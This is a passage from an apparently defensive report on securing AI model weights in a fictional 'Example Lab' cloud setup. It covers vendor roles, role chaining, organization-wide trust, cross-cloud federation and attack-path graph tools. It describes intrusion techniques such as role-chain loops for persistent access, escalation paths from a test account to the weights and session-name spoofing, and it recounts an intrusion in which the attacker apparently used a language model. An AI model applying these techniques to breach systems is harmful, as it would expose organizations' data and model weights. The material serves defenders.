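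Google's investigators first thought the theft involved only Salesforce. Two days after publishing their findings, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, advised customers to treat every token that Drift stored or used as potentially compromised. The software company Elastic found that its Salesforce data was safe but that a separate Drift connection had exposed one email account. Elastic had not been told it was affected and investigated on its own initiative.

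Salesloft took Drift offline and replaced its customers' tokens and its own credentials. It also improved its logging, shortened internal sessions and reduced the permissions given to staff and software.

The customers' tokens were stored credentials, so this was not an attack on AWS roles. But an intruder who controls a vendor's AWS environment might also be able to assume customers' roles from there, despite the external IDs.

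Praetorian sees one advantage in stored keys, which is that the vendor has to tell its customers to replace them if they are stolen. A vendor that uses roles might say nothing about a theft, arguing that the credentials have already expired, even though the intruder could have renewed them repeatedly. That is a good reason for the contract to require the vendor to report breaches, but not to go back to permanent keys.

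### The vendor role Example Lab should grant

Example Audit's current role can read and decrypt stored objects. The vendor needs neither permission, because its job is to look for faulty settings. Limiting the role to reading settings seems a better choice for Example Lab than keeping the vendor out of the weights account altogether, because a faulty setting would do the most harm there. The limited role also complies with RAND's rule against third-party access.

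The new role's trust policy would be:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "sts:AssumeRole",
    "Principal": {
      "AWS": "arn:aws:iam::777788889999:role/outbound-scanner"
    },
    "Condition": {
      "StringEquals": {
        "sts:ExternalId": "3f6c1e0a-8b1d-4c57-9a42-5d0e7b9c2f11"
      }
    }
  }]
}
```

The principal is one role in Example Audit's account instead of the whole account, so an intruder who takes over an unrelated program there cannot use Example Lab's role directly. Datadog Security Labs warns that this is inconvenient for the vendor, which can never rename its role and loses access to every customer if it deletes the role and creates another with the same name. Some vendors will therefore refuse. The external ID is a random value that Example Audit generated for Example Lab's account alone.

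The permission policy lists the settings the vendor may read and explicitly denies access to the data:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": [
        "s3:ListAllMyBuckets",
        "s3:GetBucketPolicy",
        "s3:GetBucketPublicAccessBlock",
        "s3:GetEncryptionConfiguration",
        "kms:ListKeys",
        "kms:GetKeyPolicy",
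        "iam:ListRoles",
        "iam:GetRole"
      ],
      "Resource": "*"
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": ["s3:GetObject", "s3:GetObjectVersion", "kms:Decrypt"],
      "Resource": "*"
    }
  ]
}
```

The first rule does not allow those actions, but an engineer might later attach ReadOnlyAccess to get a failed scan working. The denial would still stop the vendor from reading the files, because AWS gives a denial priority over any permission. The organization-level policy that lets only the weight-reader role decrypt would also block the vendor's role from decrypting, because that role belongs to Example Lab's account even while the vendor is using it.

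Example Lab should ask Example Audit for a current list of its network addresses and raise an alarm if a request for the role comes from any other address. Datadog Security Labs suggests this for vendors whose addresses change too often for customers to allow only those addresses. The alarm would catch an intruder who used the vendor's credentials from another network, but not one working from the vendor's own machines.

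When the contract ends, Example Lab has to delete the role, because the vendor cannot. Praetorian found that customers often leave such roles behind after a trial. Some vendors then let another customer register the same AWS account, which reopens the confused-deputy problem if the vendor's external IDs are faulty.

With the new role, an intruder inside Example Audit could no longer read the weights. They could still read every trust policy in the account and learn which outside identities to target next.

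## Role chaining and organization-wide trust across many cloud accounts

Many of the identities in those trust policies belong to the developer itself, because large companies divide their cloud work among many accounts. AWS's *SEC03-BP05 Define permission guardrails for your organization* (2024) recommends this division as the first step in limiting permissions. By default, identities in one account have no access to another, even when the same company owns both, so a mistake in a test account should not affect the others.

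AWS groups a company's accounts into an organization. One of them, the management account, creates the others and sets limits on them. The rest are member accounts, which the company can sort into organizational units such as "research" and "production". Engineers who release software into production accounts and auditors who inspect all the accounts usually get access through roles that trust identities in other accounts.

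### From the deploy role to the infrastructure role

Example Lab's deploy role is in account 111122223333, and its infrastructure role is in the weights account, 444455556666. A build job gets from one to the other in four steps:

1. The job exchanges its identity token for the deploy role's temporary credentials.
2. It uses those credentials to request the infrastructure role.
3. AWS checks the policies on both sides.
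4. If both allow the request, AWS returns a second set of temporary credentials, for the infrastructure role.

On the caller's side, the deploy role's permission policy must contain a rule like this:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "sts:AssumeRole",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:iam::444455556666:role/infrastructure"
}
```

On the other side, the infrastructure role's trust policy must accept the deploy role:

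```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Principal": { "AWS": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/deploy" },
  "Action": "sts:AssumeRole"
}
```

The new session has the infrastructure role's permissions and none of the deploy role's. According to AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity*, the caller's own policies do not affect what the new session may do. This includes denials, so if Example Lab barred the deploy role from accessing the weight bucket, that rule would stop applying as soon as the job switched roles.

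AWS's *Methods to assume a role* states that a chained session can last at most one hour, even if the role normally allows 12. The limit applies to each session, not to the chain, so the job can keep requesting the infrastructure role while the deploy role's credentials are valid. If those credentials last 12 hours, a final request just before they expire extends the job's access to nearly 13 hours.

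A role chain can continue indefinitely if it forms a loop, such as two roles that trust each other or one role that trusts itself. *Persistent AWS access with role chain juggling* (2020) describes how testers from the security company SpecterOps used this method. They were capturing a client's temporary credentials as they appeared in a log, and wanted to keep access for longer than 12 hours, so they used each temporary session to obtain the next. Few people would create a loop on purpose, but a role can renew itself if its trust policy accepts its whole account and its permissions allow the request. Anyone responding to an intrusion should break the loop before cancelling sessions, because AWS's usual method cancels only those issued before a chosen time.

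Elastic's detection rule *AWS STS Role Chaining* raises an alert the first time one role assumes another. It should catch an intruder who tries an unusual pair of roles, but would miss one who follows Example Lab's chain, because the pipeline uses that pair regularly.

### A path from a test account to the weights

The deploy role's route to the weights account is at least deliberate. Suppose that three teams at Example Lab also make these decisions:

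| Account | What the team allows | Why it seems reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Every researcher is an administrator | The account holds nothing valuable |
| Shared tools | The artifact-sync role trusts the whole test account | Tests need the company's internal software packages |
| Weights | The checkpoint-reader role trusts only artifact-sync | The tools team copies finished checkpoints to the evaluation team |

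Anyone who takes over one researcher's account can now go from the test account to artifact-sync, then to checkpoint-reader, and copy the checkpoints. The weights team trusted a single named role, as security guides recommend. To see the problem, it would have had to read the trust policy of a role in another team's account. The organization-level denial on decryption wouldn't block the last step, because somebody must have exempted checkpoint-reader for the copying to work at all.

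AWS once encouraged a similar arrangement. Token Security's *AWS Built a Security Tool. It Introduced a Security Risk* (2025) describes a free AWS tool that looks for risky access between accounts. The tool uses a central "hub" role that can assume a role in every account it inspects. AWS told customers to put the hub in any member account except the management account, but didn't mention how secure that account should be. One of Token Security's customers had put it in a development account, so an intruder there could have entered the production and management accounts.

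The tool's roles could list other roles, buckets and the names of secrets, and read encryption key policies. This would have helped an intruder locate data, but they would have needed another flaw to reach it. AWS corrected the instructions on January 28, 2025, but this did not fix hubs that customers had already installed.

Token Security, which sells a product that finds such paths, proposes in *Secure Cross-Account Access is Tricky. Four Common Dangerous Misconceptions* (2025) that a less secure account should never have access to a more sensitive one. Example Lab's test account clearly breaks this rule. The rule is harder to apply to central tools, since an audit or deployment system has to enter sensitive accounts to be useful. The practical version is to protect the tool's account to the same standard as the most sensitive account it can enter, as AWS now tells users of its hub to do.

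### Trusting a whole account or the whole organization

The artifact-sync role trusts "arn:aws:iam::" followed by the test account's number and ":root", the form that vendors' customers often use. AWS warns that this may admit more identities than the author intended. Hacking the Cloud, a reference site for security testers, notes that each caller still needs its own permission to request the role. This requirement offers limited protection, because an administrator can grant themselves the permission, and teams sometimes give ordinary roles permission to request any role.

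Token Security goes further and argues that trusting one role amounts to trusting its entire account. This is true of the account's administrators, who can change who may use the role, but it overstates the risk from everyone else. In Example Lab's test account, where every researcher is an administrator, naming one role in the trust policy instead of the whole account would add almost no protection. In an account with three administrators and 200 roles, it would exclude nearly all of the roles.

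An even broader trust accepts every account in the organization:

```json
"Principal": { "AWS": "*" },
"Condition": {
  "StringEquals": { "aws:PrincipalOrgID": "o-examplelab" }
}
```

AWS explains how to use this condition in an encryption key's policy to avoid listing every account number. For a key that protects weights, the list would be short anyway, and the convenience is a danger. If Example Lab buys a startup and adds its accounts to the organization, they meet the condition that day, without anyone editing the key policy. The corrected version names the role that needs the key:

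```json
"Principal": { "AWS": "arn:aws:iam::444455556666:role/weight-reader" }
```

AWS also has a condition that limits access to a single organizational unit. This is a fair compromise for shared software, but anyone who can move accounts between units can grant access.

### Default roles and organization-wide tools

Some routes into the weights account exist because of how the company created or manages the account:

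| Route | Where it starts | What it can do in the weights account |
|---|---|---|
| OrganizationAccountAccessRole | The management account | Everything an administrator can |
| Audit roles of AWS Control Tower, a service that sets up and supervises accounts | The audit account | Read stored objects, or act as an administrator |
| CloudFormation StackSets, which deploy one template to many accounts | The management account or a delegated administrator | Create resources, including roles |
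| IAM Identity Center, which manages employees' logins | The management account or a delegated administrator | Change which people have access |

AWS automatically creates the first role in every member account that a company makes through its organization. The role has full administrative permissions and trusts the whole management account, although the caller still needs permission to assume it. An account that joins by invitation gets the role only if someone creates it.

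Intruders know the default role name, OrganizationAccountAccessRole. Brucato and Clark (2026), in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*, describe an attack that their employer, Sysdig, observed in November 2025. The intruder, who seems to have relied heavily on a language model, started with keys left in a public bucket and became an administrator of one member account by replacing the code of a small cloud program. They then tried to use the default role in every account they could list and in a few that did not belong to the victim. One of those account IDs, 123456789012, looks like a model made it up.

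The attempt on the management account failed because that account has no such role. In other member accounts, the default trust policy should also have blocked the request, because it did not come from the management account. Within the first account, the intruder used six roles and five users, sometimes assuming one role solely to reach another.

Control Tower's audit account needs more protection than an account used only for auditing. According to AWS, one of its roles can read storage objects across the organization, and another can assume a role with administrator permissions in each managed account. Only AWS Lambda functions can assume these two audit account roles directly, so anyone who can create a Lambda function in the audit account and give it one of them has a path to the weights. Encrypting the weights with the developer's own key may stop the read-only role from reading them,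 but not the administrator role.

Delegated administration lets a member account run one AWS service for the whole organization. This is a sensible way to keep people out of the management account, but it makes the member account nearly as powerful. AWS's *Register a delegated administrator member account* says the management account cannot restrict a StackSets delegate to particular organizational units. A delegate could therefore deploy a template that creates a new role in the weights account. Securosis' *Own (or PWN) the Org with CloudFormation StackSets* treats StackSets as full administrator access to the organization and suggests considering its self-managed form. With that form, someone must first create a role in each target account, so Example Lab could exclude the weights account by not creating the role there.

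*Out of Sight, Beneath the Surface* (Zamir, 2025) found that a ready-made AWS policy for GuardDuty, the AWS threat-detection service, also let the holder make any member account the delegated administrator for other services. An intruder who controlled an identity with that policy in the management account could have given a compromised test account control of employees' logins. AWS has released a corrected version, and companies should check that they aren't still using the original.

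Zamir also suggests assigning sensitive services to a locked-down account in advance, reasoning that each service can have only one delegate. That doesn't work for StackSets, which allow up to five.

### Inherited access in Google Cloud and Azure

Google Cloud has projects instead of accounts, and companies arrange them in folders under an organization. A grant on a folder covers every project inside it. *Roles impersonate or manage Service Accounts used at organizational level*, from the security scanning tool Prowler, warns against granting impersonation roles this high in the hierarchy. If Example Lab gave a deployment program the Service Account Token Creator role on its research folder, the program could act as every service account there, including any created later to read model weights. A project's owner cannot remove the inherited grant from within the project.

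Service accounts can also form chains. Google Cloud's *Create short-lived credentials for multiple service accounts* explains that each account in the chain needs the Token Creator role on the next. This grant on the target is sufficient, whereas AWS also requires a permission on the caller's side for cross-account access. A reviewer on Google Cloud therefore has one less place to catch a mistake.

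Azure's closest equivalent to an account is a subscription, and management groups serve as folders. A role assigned on a management group applies to all its subscriptions, which Microsoft presents as a convenience. A root management group at the top contains everything. According to Microsoft's *What are Azure management groups?*, no one has access to the root group by default, but Global Administrators of Entra, the identity service, can give themselves access. They then receive a role that lets them assign access in any subscription, including one that holds weights. Microsoft advises removing this access after use. A permission graph should include this path even when no one has the access, because a Global Administrator can restore it at any time.

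### What organization-level restrictions can block

A resource control policy limits who can use the resources in member accounts, wherever the caller comes from, whereas a service control policy restricts the caller. A role counts as a resource here. AWS's *Resource control policies (RCPs)* lists role assumption among the operations covered, along with operations on storage and encryption keys.

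| Situation | Service control policy | Resource control policy |
|---|---|---|
| The test account's identities request a role in the weights account | Can block it, if attached to the test account | Can block it, if attached to the weights account |
| An outside company requests a role in the weights account | Cannot block it | Can block it |
| The management account uses its own resources | Cannot block it | Cannot block it |
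| An AWS service acts through a service-linked role, which AWS defines for that service's use | Cannot block it | Cannot block it |

When someone from the management account assumes a role in a member account, the member account's service control policies apply to that session. A policy that denies decryption would therefore restrict even OrganizationAccountAccessRole. But an administrator of the management account can remove the policy first, so it doesn't protect against that person.

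AWS's *Effectively implementing resource control policies in a multi-account environment* gives a sample policy that blocks role requests from outside the organization. It addresses a common problem in large companies, where application teams write their own trust policies and may trust the wrong outside account. The policy would not affect Example Lab's chain, because the deploy role belongs to the organization. It also covers only `sts:AssumeRole`, so build jobs that present a GitHub token need a separate rule because they use a different operation.

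An organization-wide policy that stops outside accounts from assuming roles needs exceptions for vendors. AWS suggests tagging the roles vendors use and allowing only the vendor's account to assume a tagged role. Someone then has to control who can set the tag. AWS also recommends searching the logs for legitimate outside callers and trying the policy on test accounts first.

### Two ways to cut Example Lab's chain

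The first change removes the trust between the two roles. Example Lab could delete the deploy role's permission to assume the infrastructure role, but an administrator of the deploy role's account could restore it. Editing the infrastructure role's trust policy as well is better, because only someone with the necessary permissions in the weights account can undo that edit. The separate storage pipeline's build jobs would then assume the infrastructure role directly through federation.

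The extra work falls mainly on releases that change both the software and the storage. Each becomes two deployments that have to happen in the right order, and someone must be available to run the second. One small gain is that a long storage migration would no longer need to renew its session halfway through. *Managing AWS credentials for long-running jobs*, from the infrastructure deployment company Spacelift, tells customers that chained credentials fail on jobs longer than an hour, while a role assumed directly can last up to 12 hours.

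The second cut is a resource control policy on the weights account:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Principal": "*",
    "Action": "sts:AssumeRole",
    "Resource": "*",
    "Condition": {
      "StringNotEqualsIfExists": {
        "aws:PrincipalAccount": ["444455556666", "777788889999"]
      },
      "BoolIfExists": { "aws:PrincipalIsAWSService": "false" }
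    }
  }]
}
```

It denies role requests from every account except the weights account and Example Audit's, but exempts AWS services. This blocks the deploy role and also artifact-sync, whose path nobody had noticed. A careless change to a trust policy inside the weights account could not reopen either path.

The policy is more disruptive than the first version because it also locks out the management account's default role and could break Control Tower. Example Lab would have to list more accounts or manage this one separately. In an emergency, an administrator might have to detach the policy before anyone could get in. That delay seems acceptable for one account that few people use, but probably not for all of the company's accounts.

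Example Lab should make the first cut in any case, since the deploy role doesn't need the infrastructure role. The second cut is worth adding if the lab has too many accounts for anyone to check every trust policy. It would not stop StackSets, which AWS runs through service-linked roles, and the serving cluster could still assume the weight-reader role from a second cloud through federation.

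## Federation between clouds for training and serving

Example Lab keeps its weights in AWS and serves its models from a cluster in Google Cloud. Real developers also spread their work over several providers, because one provider may not have enough chips and because customers often want a model in the cloud they already use. In October 2025 Anthropic announced that it would use up to a million of Google's AI chips, and in the same announcement called Amazon its primary training partner. Google also sells its cloud customers access to Claude. Less than two weeks after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI, which had long relied on Microsoft's Azure, signed a $38 billion agreement with AWS that covered training models and running ChatGPT. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI explained in these announcements how weights get from one provider to another.

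Weights trained in one cloud must be transferred before another cloud can serve them. Either a program on the training side sends them or a program on the serving side fetches them, and that program needs credentials that the other cloud accepts. *A Multi-Cloud Framework for Zero-Trust Workload Authentication* (Deochake, Murphy and Gearheart, 2025) describes the usual shortcut, which is to give a program running in Google Cloud a permanent AWS key. Federation replaces the key with an exchange like the one for build jobs, except that the program's own cloud or cluster confirms its identity.

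### AWS identities in Google Cloud

Google Cloud can recognize a program on AWS in two ways. The older one, which Google Cloud's *Configure Workload Identity Federation with AWS or Azure VMs* explains, uses no identity token. The program signs a request that asks AWS who the caller is, but hands it to Google instead of sending it. Google forwards the request, and AWS replies with the caller's account number and full name. For a machine with a role attached, the name looks like this:

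```text
arn:aws:sts::444455556666:assumed-role/weight-publisher/i-0a1b2c3d4e5f67890
```

The full AWS name contains the account, the role and a session name. For a machine, AWS sets the session name to the machine's ID, but a program that assumes a role by request normally picks its own. Google's sample settings copy the session name into a field for the machine, whatever the role. If a developer granted access based on that field alone, anyone who could assume any role in the account could gain access by naming their session after the machine. It is safer to grant access to the full name and to let only machines assume the role.

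The sample settings also record the role's name without its account, so roles from two accounts in one pool could match if they share a name. The default mapping in Google Cloud's overview keeps the account number and avoids this.

The newer way relies on outbound identity federation, which AWS launched in November 2025. An administrator turns it on for an account, and AWS creates an issuer address for that account alone. A program whose role has permission can then request an identity token, which lasts five minutes by default and an hour at most. AWS's *Understanding token claims* lists what the token can contain, and some of it is much better evidence than the rest:

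| Claim | Content | Who decides the value |
|---|---|---|
| `sub` | The role | AWS |
| `ec2_source_instance_arn` | The machine, if the request came from one | AWS |
| `lambda_source_function_arn` | The small cloud program, if the request came from one | AWS |
| `principal_tags` | Labels on the role or session | Whoever can label the role or start a labeled session |
| `request_tags` | Up to 50 extra labels | The program that requests the token |

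A request tag such as "environment: production" can be trusted only if an AWS policy limits who can set it. AWS's *Controlling access with IAM policies* explains how to do that, and how to restrict a role to certain audiences and a maximum token lifetime. The older method needs no configuration in AWS, which is convenient but leaves AWS administrators without these controls. A developer that switches to tokens should therefore delete the old provider in Google Cloud, or both routes will stay open.

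### Google and Entra identities in AWS

In the other direction, a program on Google Cloud can request an identity token for its service account and exchange it for an AWS role. AWS supports Google's issuer without any registration. But Google uses that issuer for all its customers, and the names of AWS's conditions are misleading. The blog post *Authenticating to AWS by using a Google Cloud service account and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity* (2021) works out how they correspond to the token:

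| AWS condition | Field in Google's token | Value for a service account |
|---|---|---|
| `accounts.google.com:sub` | `sub` | Its permanent number |
| `accounts.google.com:aud` | `azp` | Its email address |
| `accounts.google.com:oaud` | `aud` | Whatever audience the program asked for |

If an engineer puts the token's audience under `aud`, as for GitHub, the policy rejects the job. Moving the value to `oaud` makes the check work but adds almost no security, because any service account can request any audience. According to the post, checking the number as well as the email address has little benefit. For a role that reads weights, though, the number is worth checking, because if someone deletes and recreates a service account, its address stays the same but its number changes.

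Since February, AWS has also let policies check some claims specific to Google. AWS's list of conditions includes the customer's organization number. Checking it would keep out other companies' service accounts even if an engineer got the rest of the policy wrong. None of the Google conditions on the list identifies the machine.

The issuer address in an Azure token contains the customer's Entra tenant ID, so other companies' tokens fail the issuer check. The subject is the object ID of a managed identity, and administrators can attach that identity to one machine or many. AWS warns that trusting the tenant without further conditions can be too permissive, and recommends checking both the audience and the subject.

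### Clusters that issue their own tokens

A Kubernetes cluster can act as an issuer itself. It runs programs in pods, sorts the pods into namespaces, and gives each pod a service account, which is an identity inside the cluster and separate from Google Cloud's service accounts. The cluster signs a token with a subject such as this:

```text
system:serviceaccount:serving:model-server
```

The token identifies the service account "model-server" in the namespace "serving". According to Google Cloud's *Configure Workload Identity Federation with Kubernetes*, it also includes the pod's name. It doesn't show what code the pod runs.

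The receiving cloud needs the cluster's public keys. It can download them from the issuer's address. If the cluster isn't on the internet, an administrator can upload them to Google Cloud instead. Anthropic offers a similar option to customers whose clusters connect to its platform. Uploading is more work when the keys change, but it avoids a danger that Google Cloud describes, where someone who controls a load balancer in front of the issuer could redirect the download to their own keys and then sign tokens for any identity in the cluster.

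SPIFFE, the open standard that Avirneni recommends for build jobs, works the same way in every cloud. It gives a program a name such as `spiffe://example-lab/serving/model-server`, where "example-lab" is the trust domain, the area that one authority controls. Avirneni explains that SPIRE, the software usually used to implement SPIFFE, first checks the machine, for example through its cloud's records or a security chip. It then checks the program against a registered description, which can include the Kubernetes service account if the program runs in a cluster. If both checks succeed, SPIRE issues a short-lived certificate or identity token.

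Of these schemes, only SPIFFE can attest to a particular process, but the attestation is only as precise as the process's registered description. If the description lists only the Kubernetes service account, the attestation proves little more about the program than the cluster's own token would. SPIRE also needs an agent on every machine, which is partly why Deochake and colleagues chose ordinary OIDC tokens.

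### The weakest administrator in the other cloud

An accurate token doesn't prove that the right person started the program. Suppose five people administer Example Lab's weights account and 40 others administer its serving cloud. If each of the 40 can start a pod with the trusted identity, an intruder can reach the weights by compromising any one of 45 people.

| Identity that the weight-holding cloud trusts | Who in the other cloud can obtain it |
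|---|---|
| AWS role | Anyone who can assume it, change its trust policy or run code on a machine that has it |
| Google service account | Anyone who can attach it to a machine or request tokens for it |
| Azure managed identity | Anyone who can attach it to a machine |
| Kubernetes service account | Anyone who can start a pod that uses it, or request tokens for it |
| SPIFFE identity | Anyone who can edit the registered descriptions or control the SPIRE server |

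The table should also include anyone who can grant themselves one of these permissions and any intruder with full control of a machine that runs the trusted program.

AWS can limit what the resulting session does, including any role chaining, but it has no record of who started the pod. An employee who needs a colleague's approval to read weights in AWS might be able to start a pod in the serving cloud without approval. Stricter conditions in AWS don't prevent this, because the pod's token is genuine. The developer has to protect the serving cloud's administrators, deployment pipelines and cluster settings as carefully as the weights account.

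### Mistakes in Google's federation settings

When the weights are stored in Google Cloud, its own settings can add to the problem. Tenable's *How Attackers Can Exploit GCP’s Multicloud Workload Solution*, whose log sample dates from January 2023, identifies two risky defaults and one dangerous permission.

The first default gave every identity in a pool access to the service account that the administrator was connecting. In Tenable's example, the pool contained identities from AWS, Azure and GitHub, so an intruder who compromised any of them could use a service account meant only for the production AWS account.

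The second default was a blank attribute condition. For an AWS provider, this accepts every role in the chosen account, including support, audit and outside vendors' roles. Combined with the first default, it could let a vendor that may only read settings in AWS read weights in Google Cloud. Google's current instructions still treat the condition as optional for AWS. An administrator can fill it in with a single role:

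```text
Faulty:     (blank)
Corrected:  assertion.arn.startsWith('arn:aws:sts::444455556666:assumed-role/weight-publisher/')
```

The `iam.workloadIdentityPoolProviders.update` permission is dangerous because an intruder who has it can change a provider to trust their own AWS account and then use whatever access the pool already has. Permission to add a provider to an existing pool is similarly dangerous. Creating a new pool gives an intruder no access by itself, because they would also need permission to grant the pool access to a service account.

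Google's guidance covers a subtler form of spoofing, in which two providers in one pool produce the same subject. Suppose a developer adds its production and test clusters to one pool. Anyone who can create a "serving" namespace and a "model-server" service account in the test cluster can then get the same Google identity as the production server, and the two are indistinguishable in Google's audit logs. The remedy is to use one provider per pool. AWS puts the issuer's name in each condition, so two clusters would not be confused under Example Lab's role.

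Google also advises against connecting the same identity provider twice, because an administrator may remove an outside program's access through one connection without knowing about the other. It recommends keeping all pools in a dedicated project with few administrators and using an organization policy to block new providers elsewhere. To limit privilege escalation, Google suggests giving each application its own service account, in the same project as the data the application needs.

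### SentinelOne's multi-cloud framework

The most detailed account of cloud-to-cloud federation in a large company comes from SentinelOne, a security company with more than 100 Kubernetes clusters across AWS, Google Cloud and Azure. Deochake and colleagues describe how the company set out to replace thousands of stored credentials with tokens. Clusters in Google Cloud present their own tokens to AWS, while programs on AWS reach Google Cloud through the older signed-request method.

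SentinelOne reports that the average credential now lasts less than 60 minutes, that setting up access between clouds takes minutes instead of days, and that checking access for an audit takes an estimated 80 percent less effort. The faster setup may also improve security, since engineers have less reason to take shortcuts when the safe method is quick. The company doesn't explain how it arrived at the 80 percent estimate or say how many old keys it has deleted.

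They did not test the system against attacks. Their claim that risk fell by "several orders of magnitude" rests on a formula:

```text
Old risk  ∝  number of keys × lifetime of a key × damage from one key
New risk  ∝  number of logins × lifetime of a credential × damage from one credential
```

The paper includes no measurements for its formula, and for a program that runs all year, the changes in the first two terms cancel out. One year-long key becomes 8,760 one-hour logins, so the product is the same. Any reduction would have to come from the third term. The paper attributes the reduction mainly to the token's audience, but the audience only determines which service accepts the token, and the damage depends on the role's permissions.

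Federation helps against someone who finds an old credential, as it does for build jobs, but the formula doesn't measure that benefit. It also captures little of the risk from an intruder who controls a running program and can keep requesting new tokens, even though the paper's threat model includes such an intruder.

The framework's Google Cloud example also has a weak point. Its condition requires the AWS caller's name to end with a particular role and session name. If callers can choose the session name, checking it gives no extra protection against someone who can assume the role.

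### Narrowing the serving cluster's access

Suppose Example Lab first set up the weight-reader role to trust its serving cluster and checked only the audience. Any pod can request a token with that audience. The lab can narrow the access in three steps:

| Change | What can read weights afterwards |
|---|---|
| None, only the audience is checked | Any pod in the cluster can read every model |
| Require a subject that matches `system:serviceaccount:serving:*` | Any pod in the "serving" namespace can read every model |
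| Require the exact subject | Pods that use one service account can read every model |
| Limit the role's permissions to one folder and one key | Pods that use one service account can read one model |

AWS's rule against missing subject conditions applies to issuers that it recognizes as shared, so it may not catch the first version. The finished trust policy contains this statement, in which CLUSTER_ISSUER stands for the cluster's issuer address without its https prefix:

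```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "sts:AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity",
  "Principal": {
    "Federated": "arn:aws:iam::444455556666:oidc-provider/CLUSTER_ISSUER"
  },
  "Condition": {
    "StringEquals": {
      "CLUSTER_ISSUER:aud": "sts.amazonaws.com",
      "CLUSTER_ISSUER:sub": "system:serviceaccount:serving:model-server"
    }
  }
}
```

The role's permission policy needs only two statements:

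```json
[
  {
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "s3:GetObject",
    "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-lab-weights/model-a/*"
  },
  {
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "kms:Decrypt",
    "Resource": "arn:aws:kms:us-east-1:444455556666:key/MODEL_A_KEY"
  }
]
```

Each model should have its own encryption key, so that a later mistake in the folder permission doesn't expose the other models. A second model would need its own role and service account, and an exemption from the organization-level rule that denies decryption.

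Anyone who can create pods in the "serving" namespace can normally run them under any service account there. The namespace should therefore contain only the model server, and only the release pipeline should be able to deploy to it. Running the server on dedicated machines protects its token from an intruder who takes over another machine in the cluster. If the cluster has fixed outgoing network addresses, the role can also reject requests from other addresses.

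Example Lab could also reverse the direction by having a program in the weights account use an AWS outbound token to write each released model to a Google Cloud bucket, which the cluster would read. No identity in the serving cloud would then have access to the weights account, so a careless change to a role in that account couldn't expose unreleased models or checkpoints to the cluster. Servers would also start faster because they wouldn't have to fetch the model from another cloud. However, the lab would have to protect a second set of storage permissions and keys, and the serving cloud's administrators could still reach every copied model.

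## How attack-path tools represent trust from outside the organization

To find every route to its weights, Example Lab would have to read hundreds of policies across its AWS accounts and work out how they combine. Attack-path tools do this automatically and produce a permission graph. They are most reliable when they can collect data on both ends of an edge. Build jobs, vendors and clusters in other clouds are outside those accounts, so a tool has full data on the role that trusts them but little or none on who can use that trust.

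### From policies to paths

SpecterOps' *AWSHound* (2026) explains how one free tool builds such a graph. AWSHound prepares AWS data for BloodHound, SpecterOps' program for storing and searching permission graphs. The work has four steps:

1. AWSHound collects users, roles, trust policies, permission policies and organization-level limits. It reads these settings and changes nothing.
2. It decides which actions are possible, such as whether the deploy role can assume the infrastructure role, by combining the policies on both sides with the organization-level limits.
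3. It adds an edge for each action that passes.
4. BloodHound searches for chains of edges from a chosen starting point to a target.

Tools differ most in the second step. SpecterOps gives the example of a deployment role whose permission policy lets it create a Lambda function and give that function any role in the account. AWS would refuse such a request because the deployment role also has a permissions boundary that omits `iam:PassRole`. A tool that reads only the permission policy would report a path to administrator access that does not exist.

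Some conditions depend on the request, such as the network address it comes from, so no tool can evaluate them in advance. AWSHound keeps a permission if a request might satisfy its condition, and ignores a denial if a request might not be subject to it. This produces some false paths, which is safer than hiding real ones. Encryption keys are an exception. AWSHound draws no edge to a key if it could not collect the key's policy, or if the identity using the key is in a different account.

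AWSHound produced a graph of about 160,000 nodes and 10.5 million edges in roughly 15 minutes for an organization with more than 500 accounts. A graph that size is too large to check by eye, so an analyst depends on the search and needs to understand its limits. AWSHound collects storage buckets only if the user asks for them, and it skips any account it can't enter, recording this in its log.

BloodHound's search follows only 36 of AWSHound's 156 kinds of edge, chosen because they let an intruder move to a new position. The 36 exclude edges to encryption keys and the edge for rewriting a key's policy. A search from the documentation website to the weights' key could therefore find nothing even though a path exists. A safer method is to list the identities that can use the key or change its policy, then search for paths to them.

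An intruder can also change permissions along the way, which creates edges that were not in the original graph. Hu and Khurshid (2023), in *TAC*, a paper since revised, handle this by repeating one calculation:

```text
access of A  =  A's own permissions  +  access of every B that A can take on
```

Their tool applies this rule to every identity until nothing changes. If the intruder's starting point then has a permission that can open another edge, the tool adds the edge and recalculates. In Example Lab's graph, the documentation website would first gain the infrastructure role's permissions, which include rewriting the bucket and key policies, so the next round would add an edge to the weights. To find which permissions open edges, Hu and Khurshid reviewed more than 14,000 AWS operations and condensed the results into 219 templates.

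### Edges that start where the tool has no data

For the deploy role, AWS's data contains the address of GitHub's issuer and the pattern `repo:example-lab/*`. It does not list the matching repositories, the people who can change them or the rules that protect their branches. For the audit role, it contains the vendor's account number and nothing about the vendor's staff or programs. A tool's designers can represent the missing end in several ways:

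| Start of the edge | What it exaggerates | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| One node for the issuer | A role limited to one environment looks as exposed as a role open to every repository | Which repositories the policy admits, and how many |
| One node per repository | An unreviewed branch looks the same as a protected environment | Repositories that do not exist yet, and deleted ones whose names someone could take over |
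| A node for "anyone on this platform" | Access looks public even if the policy has a restriction that the tool cannot interpret | The difference between the company's engineers and strangers |
| An opaque vendor account | Every identity in the vendor's account seems able to use the role | How well the vendor protects itself, and who could break into it |
| Joined graphs of the code host and the cloud | Some jobs seem able to get tokens that GitHub would refuse them | Settings the collector could not read, and changes since it ran |

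A good graph can use several of these node types at once. For example, the "anyone" node is accurate for a GitHub role with no subject condition, and only an issuer node shows what happens if someone compromises GitHub's token service.

An issuer node can create false paths, though. Suppose the graph has an edge from each repository to GitHub's issuer, because the issuer signs the repository's tokens, and another from the issuer to each role that trusts it. A search could then find a path from an abandoned demo repository through the issuer to a role that accepts only the inference-server repository. To prevent this, the issuer should be a starting point with no incoming edges from repositories, and each repository should connect directly to the roles that admit it.

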